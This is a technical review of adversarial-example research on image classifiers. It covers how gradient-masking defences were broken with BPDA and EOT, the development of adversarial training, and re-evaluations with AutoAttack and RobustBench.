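### Shattered gradients and a smooth stand-in

A network computes its output layer by layer in the forward pass. In the backward pass, software finds the gradient by working back through the same layers and multiplying their slopes together. If one step has a slope of zero everywhere, the whole product is zero. Athalye and colleagues call a gradient "shattered" when such a step, or a numerical fault, makes it missing or wrong.

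*Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), is an example. They wanted to stop networks from behaving too linearly, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Their defence replaces each pixel value x with a row of l digits, where the kth digit is

τₖ(x) = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A pixel of 0.69 gets the same code, so the slope between them is zero, and the seventh digit jumps to 1 just above 0.70. Ordinary PGD doesn't work on such a function, so Buckman and colleagues designed their own attack on the digits and used it to test and train the network.

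Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 50% and 80% accuracies with that attack. They then used a method of their own, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It keeps the real step in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function of similar shape. For thermometer encoding they used

τ̂ₖ(x) = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )

This has a slope of 1 for the digits that are already on and 0 for the others, so some gradient reaches the pixel. Rounding τ̂ up gives the real code. Their paper says that rounding down does, but that would turn every digit of the 0.66 pixel into 0. The error does not affect the attack, which uses only the slopes.

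Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 30% with it. The 30% is lower than the 47% for adversarial training alone, probably because Buckman and colleagues had trained their network against a weak attack. They had also reported 94.30% on MNIST under what they called the strongest known white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues did not retest this figure, because they used only the hardest dataset when a paper covered several.

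A simpler stand-in works when a defence cleans up an image without changing it much. Let g be the cleaning step and f the classifier's output. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Suppose g rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, so that 0.43 becomes 0.4. The true slope is zero, but the classifier's own slope at 0.4 may show that a brighter pixel would help the attacker. If the attack adds 0.01 per step, the pixel reaches 0.46 after three steps and rounds to 0.5, so the classifier receives a different value. The approximate gradient sometimes points the wrong way, but over many steps it is usually good enough.

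This method defeated two of the five transformations that Guo and colleagues had tried, JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels. It also cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. That defence uses a model of natural images to move each input towards a more probable image nearby. When the researchers replaced the real step with a smooth stand-in in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely, and the one on thermometer encoding was many times less effective.

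### Stochastic gradients and averaging

Other defences make a random choice each time they classify an image, so the gradient varies from run to run. An attack that uses one run per step may follow a direction that helps only for the random choice made in that run.

The defence by Xie and colleagues takes an image 299 pixels wide, enlarges it to a random size between 299 and 330, and places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide. An image of width r fits in (332 − r)² positions, so there are 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues tested an attack on a small fixed set of these. They wrote that an attack on many more would be computationally impossible and might not converge.

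An attacker does not need to cover them all. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and three other researchers had developed to make 3D-printed objects that fool classifiers, estimates the average gradient from a sample:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is a random transformation, E is the average over all such transformations, and t₁ to tₙ are n random draws. The first equality lets the attacker move the gradient inside the average, so each draw contributes its own gradient. Suppose four draws give gradients of +0.9, −0.4, +0.6 and +0.1 for one pixel. Their average is +0.3, so the attack increases the pixel's value. An attacker who used only the second draw would have decreased it.

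With fresh random draws at every step, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for every image, even when success required fooling the network on all ten runs. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. The 32.8% counts only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

Guo and colleagues' two strongest transformations are both random and non-differentiable. One deletes random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues attacked both by combining EOT with BPDA, again with complete success.

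### Vanishing gradients and a change of variables

Some defences process each image through a long chain of calculations before classifying it, so the gradient is a product of many factors. Over 200 steps, multiplying by 0.9 at each step would shrink the gradient by a factor of more than a billion, and multiplying by 1.1 would make it nearly 200 million times larger.

Defense-GAN is such a chain. It uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture resembling the training images. Given an image x, the defence searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The designers expected this to remove the attacker's changes, because the generator should produce only realistic digits. They tested the defence with an attack that tried to work back through the whole search. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the attack fooled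 the strongest model on fewer than 5% of images.

A change of variables avoids the chain. Instead of adjusting the pixels of x, the attacker adjusts z and looks for a picture that the generator can already produce:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the picture close to the original image, and ℓ is low when the classifier misclassifies the picture. A perfect search would return the same picture, so the attack never has to differentiate through the search. Athalye and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image with this attack, with an average L2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier.

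But these examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect and slightly alters even a generated picture, which was enough to undo the attack. BPDA succeeded on 45% of images. The generator can produce adversarial examples, so the designers' explanation for the defence is wrong, but the defence as built still stopped more than half of the BPDA attacks.

### Warning signs in the original papers

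Athalye and colleagues note in their slides that evaluation took up roughly half of a typical defence paper, so the designers had made a serious effort. Several had measured a sign of gradient masking without recognising it.

Buckman and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. This suggested gradient masking, because a white-box attack should do at least as well as transferred examples. An unlimited attack on Defense-GAN also failed, which suggested the same problem.

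Athalye and colleagues suggest two further checks. The first is whether an attack with many steps beats one with a single step. If it doesn't, the many-step attack has probably got stuck. The second is to try 100,000 or more random changes within the budget and see whether any works where the gradient attack failed. Every gradient-masking defence they knew of failed at least one check of this kind, though they don't claim the checks will catch every future case.

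### The correction on stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning adds randomness to a network that its owner has already trained. At each layer it keeps some units and sets the rest to zero, favouring the units with large outputs. If unit j has output hⱼ, a single draw picks it with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

The defence makes r draws and may pick the same unit more than once. It therefore keeps unit j with probability

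qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

It then divides each surviving output by qⱼ to keep the layer's average output the same. Suppose three units output 6, 3 and 1. With r = 3, the defence keeps them with probabilities 94%, 66% and 27%. With r = 6, these rise to 99.6%, 88% and 47%. A larger r means less pruning and less randomness. The designers recommended setting r to the number of units in the layer.

Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018 that the designers had tested the defence only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Their own attack summed the gradients from ten random runs at every step, and they fixed a fault caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

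That result came from a weakened copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the original design averages the network's output over many random runs, a step Carlini left out when he re-implemented it. A single run is less accurate, so he doubled r to match the published accuracy of about 83% on clean images. This made the copy less random than the real defence.

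Carlini and Dhillon, the defence's lead designer, restored the recommended r and averaged the outputs over 100 runs. The 2018 attack then produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time at ε = 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps. They write that the defence was as accurate under this attack as its original paper had claimed.

They then looked for gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on the network without pruning got the chosen label from the defended network 70% of the time. These examples worked better than ones made with full access to the defence, which was the same warning sign as in the thermometer paper. An image that gets the attacker's label is misclassified, so the defended network's accuracy on these examples could be no higher than 30%, which also showed that the defence was weak.

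The final attack used BPDA, running each image forward through the pruned network but computing the gradient on the unpruned one. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% (±0.05 percentage points). The 2018 conclusion about this defence was therefore correct, but the original experiment did not support it. Dhillon and Carlini add that BPDA does not always help, because its gradients are incorrect by design and in many cases weaken an attack.

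They say that the need for a different r should have exposed the mistake in 2018. The two versions also sampled the units differently, but this had no effect on the results. They found the problem only because both teams had released their code by the time of publication. In the 2018 slides, they answer the question "Did we get it right?" with "It's possible we didn't" and point to the public code.

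The error is also a reason to be careful with the other re-implementations, because a re-implementation can match one published figure and still differ from the original in an important way. The test of thermometer encoding is more reliable, because its re-implementation reproduced both the designers' training method and their results under attack. PixelDefend is harder to judge, because its re-implementation used a different image model.

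### Replies from the designers and disputes over the threat model

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the designers and reported two of the replies. Both concern the threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do.

Ma and colleagues replied that their measure was not meant as a defence. Their paper says the same: its main goal is to describe adversarial examples, and a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. The measure depends on how far an image's internal features are from those of its k nearest neighbours. If these distances are r₁ to rₖ, in increasing order, then

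LID = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )

A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. In one example from their paper, a clean image scored 1.53 and an adversarial one 4.36.

The reply does not settle the matter, because Ma and colleagues had also tried to evade their own detector and reported that they never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that the measure's gradient is misleading because it is computed from the image's current neighbours, which change as the image changes. They attacked only the classifier, making adversarial examples that it mislabelled with high confidence, and the detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of clean images. This result also casts doubt on the descriptive claim, because a high score may be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property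 of adversarial examples in general.

Guo and colleagues had a stronger case. They claim in their abstract that their best defence stops 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones, but the attack that brought it to 0% was white-box. They told Athalye and colleagues that the defence may be stronger when the attacker does not know exactly how it rebuilds the picture from patches. Athalye and colleagues did not test that in their 2018 study, so their results do not refute the grey-box and black-box figures. The results do contradict the abstract's explanation that randomness and a lack of gradients make the defence difficult to get around.

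Athalye and colleagues say they tested each paper under its own threat model, which is hard to reconcile with Guo's abstract. They also reject any limit on an attacker's computing time. In their view, a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. The designers of PixelDefend and random resizing, by contrast, had dismissed stronger attacks partly because of the computing time they required.

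Another objection is that some defences combine several parts, which the study broke one at a time. The slides concede this, but argue that combining weak defences seldom produces a strong one unless there is reason to think that each covers the others' weaknesses. They also say that the researchers did not usually test defences in combination with adversarial training, but did so for thermometer encoding, which made adversarial training worse, and for PixelDefend, which added nothing to it.

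### Thirteen later defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures, in most cases to that of an ordinary network.

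Tramèr and colleagues chose each of the thirteen defences to illustrate a different idea, so the sample is not random, but they did not drop any defence after seeing the results. They had the code for every defence, either from a public release or on request, so they were less likely to repeat the pruning error. The designers of twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

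Some of the defences still masked gradients. One, k-Winners-Take-All, does so on purpose by keeping only the k largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer's outputs are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the third becomes zero. If a small change to the image raises the third to 3.2, the second becomes zero instead. Because small changes like this can make the network's output jump, the gradient at one image is of little use for predicting the output at nearby images. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks that don't use gradients sometimes work better on functions that are hard to differentiate.

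They considered a different fault more serious. Some designers had used attacks that maximised a loss that did not correspond to success, so neither better gradients nor a perfect search would have helped. Suppose an attack has to change an image's label and also avoid a detector, and its loss is the sum of a score for each goal. One image might score 0 for the label and 10 for the detector, while another scores 4 for each and achieves both goals. The attack selects the first image because its total is 10 rather than 8, although the classifier still labels it correctly.

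The noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues was among the defences with this fault. Other designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence but didn't adapt it to their own. Several designers, including Buckman and colleagues, trained their networks against a weak attack and ended up with less robustness than adversarial training alone provides.

The 2018 study had needed new techniques, but Tramèr and colleagues used only known ones, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. They say that the original tests gave no good reason to believe in the ideas behind the thirteen defences, but not that those ideas are worthless. They also found that no single attack would have broken all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. That limit applies to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that other researchers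 published the same year.

The problem continued after code became widely available. In *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses* (2024), Carlini examined Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted that year, and found signs of gradient masking. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Many defences for language models have likewise held up in their designers' tests and then failed against attackers who adapted to them.

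## Adversarial training: the early defence that lasted, with smaller numbers

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while a network is learning and trains it to label them correctly. The early version used a single gradient step to make each example and gave little or no protection against stronger attacks. The version by Mądry and colleagues uses PGD, and later tests have reduced its published figures by no more than about three percentage points.

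### Training on FGSM examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples in 2013, but L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea practical with FGSM, which needs only one extra gradient per image. They trained on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its altered copy:

½ · L(x, y) + ½ · L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), y)

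The altered copy depends on the network's current weights, so the examples change during training. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network still gave its wrong labels an average probability of 81.4%.

Training with random noise did not have the same effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on images with a random change of up to ε per pixel. The networks' error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively.

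Adversarial examples made for the undefended network gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from attacking it directly. This was a small warning sign, because the same anomaly later pointed to gradient masking in thermometer encoding.

### Multi-step attacks and label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied one-step training to Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, using a variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class the network gives the lowest probability. The table compares accuracy with and without this training, at a budget of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

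| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training worked very well against the attack used in training but hardly at all against the same attack applied in smaller, repeated steps. Against the last attack in the table, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at all four budgets tested.

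One-step training teaches the network to classify only one altered point per image correctly, the one reached by following the gradient at x. The network can learn to do this by changing its gradient at x so that the step leads to a point it already classifies correctly. Other adversarial examples within the budget remain, and an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step can find them. Mądry and colleagues later saw the same failure in networks they trained on FGSM examples with large budgets, which had no robustness to PGD and also did poorly on clean images. At smaller budgets the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

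Kurakin and colleagues also found a fault in how people measured robustness to FGSM. One network they had trained on ordinary FGSM examples was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 88.7% accurate on FGSM examples with a budget of 8, so the attack appeared to help the network.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes to an image depends on that label. Suppose the attack always darkens the top left corner of dog pictures and brightens that corner in cat pictures. The network can then learn to tell dogs from cats by the brightness of that corner. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified the adversarial image made using the correct label but misclassified the one made without it.

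The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks, probably because the changes they make are less predictable. It also disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, so Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing that label with the network's prediction.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also found label leaking in the 2014 MNIST network, but in at most 79 of 10,000 test images. That is less than one percentage point, so leaking explains little of the fall in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. The 2014 figure was a fair measurement of resistance to FGSM, and its main weakness was that FGSM is a weak test.

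Kurakin and colleagues suggested that one-step training might still help against black-box attackers, because multi-step examples transferred poorly between their undefended networks. At a budget of 16, 47% to 59% of FGSM examples transferred, compared with only 9% to 15% of examples from the multi-step attack that targets the least likely class. Later attacks transferred much better, which weakens the argument.

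### The effect on clean accuracy

Goodfellow and colleagues also reported that adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary digits. The error rate of their maxout network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000.

They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, four of five runs reached 0.77% and the other 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. That average was the best published result for networks that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, though the researchers acknowledged that it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

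The gain did not recur on ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues saw accuracy on clean images fall from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. That helps when labelled data are scarce, and they cite two studies by Miyato and colleagues that found a gain. A large ImageNet network still makes many errors on its own training images, so regularising it further can reduce its accuracy.

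PGD training reduces accuracy more. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell from 99.2% with ordinary training to 98.8%, and their CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. The improvement reported in 2014 therefore appears to be genuine for the large MNIST network used then, but it is not a general benefit of adversarial training.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues started from a statement of what a robust network should achieve:

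minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over images. The inner maximum is the loss after the most damaging change an attacker can make within the budget. The outer minimum means that training looks for weights that keep this loss low on average. If the loss is low enough on an image, no change within the budget can alter the label the network gives it.

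Goodfellow and colleagues had already worked out the exact answer to the inner problem for a linear model. Suppose the model gives the correct label whenever the score w · x + b is positive. The worst L-infinity change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With w = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the score drops by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. A score of 0.30 would fall to −0.05 and the image would get the wrong label, so an image is safe only if its score is above 0.35.

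A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with PGD. Their training loop has three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Run PGD from there against the current weights, using 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST (ε = 0.3) or 7 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale).
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

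On CIFAR-10, each update needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, about eight times the work of ordinary training.

Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case image can be used to lower the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied instead on having observed that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

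They also had to show that PGD gets close to the true maximum loss. For five images from each dataset, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find points with much higher loss, though they accepted that isolated ones might exist.

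Network size mattered a great deal. A very small MNIST network could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD it gave every image the same label. This may help explain why Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from training on multi-step examples. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

The CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Mądry and colleagues called the last figure "still far from satisfactory".

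### The released networks under attack, 2017 to 2021

In the *MNIST challenge* (2017) and the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), Mądry's group then invited other researchers to attack networks it had trained in the same way. It published the code and architecture but at first kept the weights secret. Contestants submitted altered copies of the whole test set, and the organisers checked that every change was within the allowed limit before measuring accuracy. The best black-box attacks left accuracy at 92.76% on MNIST and 63.39% on CIFAR-10.

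The organisers released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, and began ranking white-box attacks. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested both networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The table gives the remaining accuracy at the original budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. The first row comes from the original paper, whose networks appear to come from separate training runs.

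| Date | Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | PGD, in the original paper | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| November and December 2017 | PGD, by the organisers | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | Best attack submitted that month | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| August 2021 | Last leading MNIST attack | 88.00% | – |

In nearly four years of attacks on the same weights, the MNIST figure fell by 1.62 points and the CIFAR-10 figure by 3.00. Part of the CIFAR-10 drop came from a light first test, which used a single run of 20 steps. Ten random restarts alone lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 45.21%. The organisers closed the MNIST challenge to new attacks in May 2022.

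Results on these networks mostly support the conjecture about gradient attacks, since even specialised attacks lowered accuracy by only a few points more than PGD did. MNIST is a slight exception. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, left accuracy at 88.56% after 5,000 queries per image, while the organisers' PGD attack left it at 89.62% after 5,000 gradient steps (100 steps from each of 50 starting points). This suggests slight gradient masking.

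### An attack outside the stated limit

Sharma and Chen (2017) argued in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* that the contest's limit of 0.3 per pixel is unrealistic, because an attacker could change a few pixels by much more without making the picture look very different.

Their attack, EAD, adds a term to the C&W attack:

minimise c · f(x + d) + β‖d‖₁ + ‖d‖₂²

The L1 norm, ‖d‖₁, is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Penalising it favours perturbations that leave most pixels unchanged and change the rest heavily. Setting β to 0 reduces the attack to the C&W attack. Sharma and Chen used 1,000 test images to make adversarial examples against three undefended MNIST networks at once, then transferred them to the Mądry network.

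At a confidence setting (κ) of 30, 94.5% of the images fooled the network, counting any wrong label as a success. The largest pixel change averaged 0.97, more than three times the limit, but the L2 norm averaged only 4.2. PGD could match this success rate only with a budget of 0.8 and an average L2 norm of 13.3, which covered the whole picture in visible noise.

The attack does not contradict the claim that the network is robust to changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, so the word "breaking" in the title overstates the result. Sharma and Chen do make a reasonable case that 0.3 per pixel is not a sensible limit. Mądry and colleagues had already said that better measures of visual similarity were an important direction for future work.

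The EAD figures do cast doubt on a secondary claim by Mądry and colleagues, who had also tested the MNIST network with PGD under the L2 norm and reported "quite good accuracy" up to a budget of 4.5. Nearly all the EAD examples fooled the network, and many must fall within that budget, since their average L2 distortion was 4.2. The L2 version of PGD therefore probably missed some adversarial examples.

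Sharma and Chen also retrained the defence, a partial check on the original result. At ε = 0.3, accuracy was 98.16% on clean digits and 91.14% under the PGD attack used in training. The original paper reported 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under a similar attack. At ε = 0.4, accuracy fell to 11.35% with or without an attack. That is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network was presumably labelling every digit "1". Sharma and Chen concluded that the method cannot be trained beyond 0.3, but they had changed only ε and the step size, and other settings might have worked.

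### How AutoAttack works

By 2020 most designers tested their defences with PGD, but they chose the step size, number of steps and loss themselves, and a poor choice could make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose any settings. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts as broken if any one succeeds.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a large step size of 2ε and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-step run, these come after about 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It does the same if it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved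 since then.

**Auto-PGD with a new loss.** Cross-entropy fails when the logits are very large, as defensive distillation had shown. Croce and Hein replaced it with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z_y − max z_i over i ≠ y ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are (12, 9, 4) and the first class is correct, the loss is −(12 − 9) / (12 − 4) = −0.375. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the loss, so large logits can no longer make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

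**FAB** searches for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of maximizing the loss within the perturbation budget. It targets nine wrong classes in turn.

**Square Attack.** This makes up to 5,000 random trials and sees only the network's output scores, so it still works when gradients are useless.

The new DLR loss lowered accuracy more than the automatic step size did. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity changes. With cross-entropy, the best ordinary PGD setting reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. With the DLR loss, Auto-PGD reduced it to 48.53%.

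Atzmon and colleagues claimed 43.17% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%, and the four attacks in AutoAttack together lowered it to 40.22%.

### The re-evaluation of more than fifty models

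Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 defence papers. They used the designers' own networks where available and otherwise retrained them with the designers' code, so they largely avoided the re-implementation errors of earlier studies. The results omit defences whose designers did not reply or could not provide a model.

AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of the 49 models without a random component. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used a PGD attack with 180 restarts. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for randomised defences. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

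| Method and designers | Reported accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with extra unlabelled images (Carmon) | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| PGD training with early stopping (Rice) | 58% | 53.4% |
| PGD training (Mądry) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| One-step training with a random start (Wong) | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu) | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 58.6% | 29.4% |
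| Restricted hidden space (Mustafa) | 32.3% | 0.3% |

In the reported figures, adversarial interpolation was the best method here and PGD training was among the weakest. When all the methods were tested the same way, interpolation did worse than PGD training. The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training, and extra data clearly improved robustness further.

Robust accuracy can be estimated closely, as with an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues. A proof showed that no attack at ε = 0.3 could reduce the network's accuracy below 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which are less than one point apart. Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.38% under their own attack.

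Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack, and it is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images for each network and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings and variety of attacks.

### RobustBench and the present CIFAR-10 figure

The website robust-ml lists open-source defences alongside independent analyses of them, but each defence has its own dataset, norm and perturbation budget, so the results cannot be compared directly. RobustBench ranks models on common tasks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and updates that figure if someone finds a stronger attack.

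In April 2026 the highest robust accuracy on its main CIFAR-10 list, with an L-infinity budget of 8, was 73.71%. The model, from a 2024 paper on the limits of adversarial robustness, is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, and it is 93.68% accurate on clean images. The network that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 ranks 79th with 44.04%, and an ordinary network scores 0%. The best known result has therefore risen by nearly 30 points, but the top model still misclassifies more than a quarter of test images when they are altered in a way that is hard to see. The newest papers on the list date from 2024, so it may not include the best current model.

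AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of some entries. MeanSparse, which modifies the leading model after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place. A BPDA attack, which uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients, reduced that to 73.10%. A defence based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker added adversarial examples transferred from the model the defence was built on. k-Winners-Take-All, which masks gradients on purpose, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger attack.

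### One-step training with a random start

PGD training took so much compute that researchers returned to the one-step method, FGSM. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong et al., 2020) showed that FGSM training could work if each perturbation started from a random point within the allowed budget, as in PGD training.

The random start makes the training examples more varied. Ordinary FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the network trains only on the corners of the permitted region. If ε is 8 and the step is 10, a pixel that starts at an offset of −5 and moves up ends at +5, while one that starts at +3 reaches +13 and is clipped to the limit of +8. The examples therefore include points inside the region, which makes it harder for the network to adapt to one predictable change.

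The method can fail in a way that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse to near zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Kurakin and colleagues had found this pattern in finished ImageNet networks. Measuring only one-step accuracy will not reveal the collapse, but testing a few images with PGD during training will, and the trainer can then stop and keep the earlier weights.

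Croce and Hein's tests support the main result. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' network fell from a reported 46.06% to 43.21%. This was less than one point below the Mądry network, even though Wong and colleagues used a smaller architecture. On MNIST, their network's accuracy fell from 88.77% to 82.93%, while the Mądry network kept 88.50%. One-step training was therefore a good substitute on CIFAR-10 at this budget, but a weaker one on MNIST.

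### Early stopping and robust overfitting

Ordinary networks often keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, when training continues long after they have fitted the training data. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, by Rice and colleagues (2020), found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy eventually starts to fall on the test images while it keeps rising on the training images, an effect known as robust overfitting. Stopping PGD training near its best point matched many of the improvements claimed for newer methods.

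The re-evaluation gives some idea of the size of the effect. Rice and colleagues' network kept 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, over nine points more than the original Mądry network. TRADES, a well-known 2019 method that replaces the training loss, kept 53.08%. These comparisons are rough because Rice and colleagues used a larger network than either. The re-evaluation also lowered their reported figure of 58% by more than four points.

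Goodfellow and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in 2014. While training their larger MNIST network, they noticed that its error on clean validation images had levelled off but its error on adversarial ones had not, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing started from the same PGD training but had a very different outcome. In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed this method, which adds a penalty when a clean image and its adversarial copy produce different logits. If the logits were (6, 1) for the clean image and (3, 2) for the adversarial copy, training would push the two pairs closer. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under a white-box PGD attack from 1.5% to 27.9%, which they described as the state of the art.

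Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated the trained network within months of the original paper, under the same threat model. They ran PGD for many more steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The network's designers reportedly withdrew the paper from that year's NeurIPS conference.

Both defences had been tested with PGD, but those results did not show which defence would hold up. Under longer attacks, the Mądry networks lost a few points of accuracy, while logit pairing lost almost all of its accuracy. Adversarial training can still make ImageNet networks more robust. One adversarially trained ImageNet network from the Robustness library, a public software package, kept 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, though at a budget of only 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, and its accuracy on clean images was 63.4%.

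## Attacks on physical objects and on text: success rates that depended on the test

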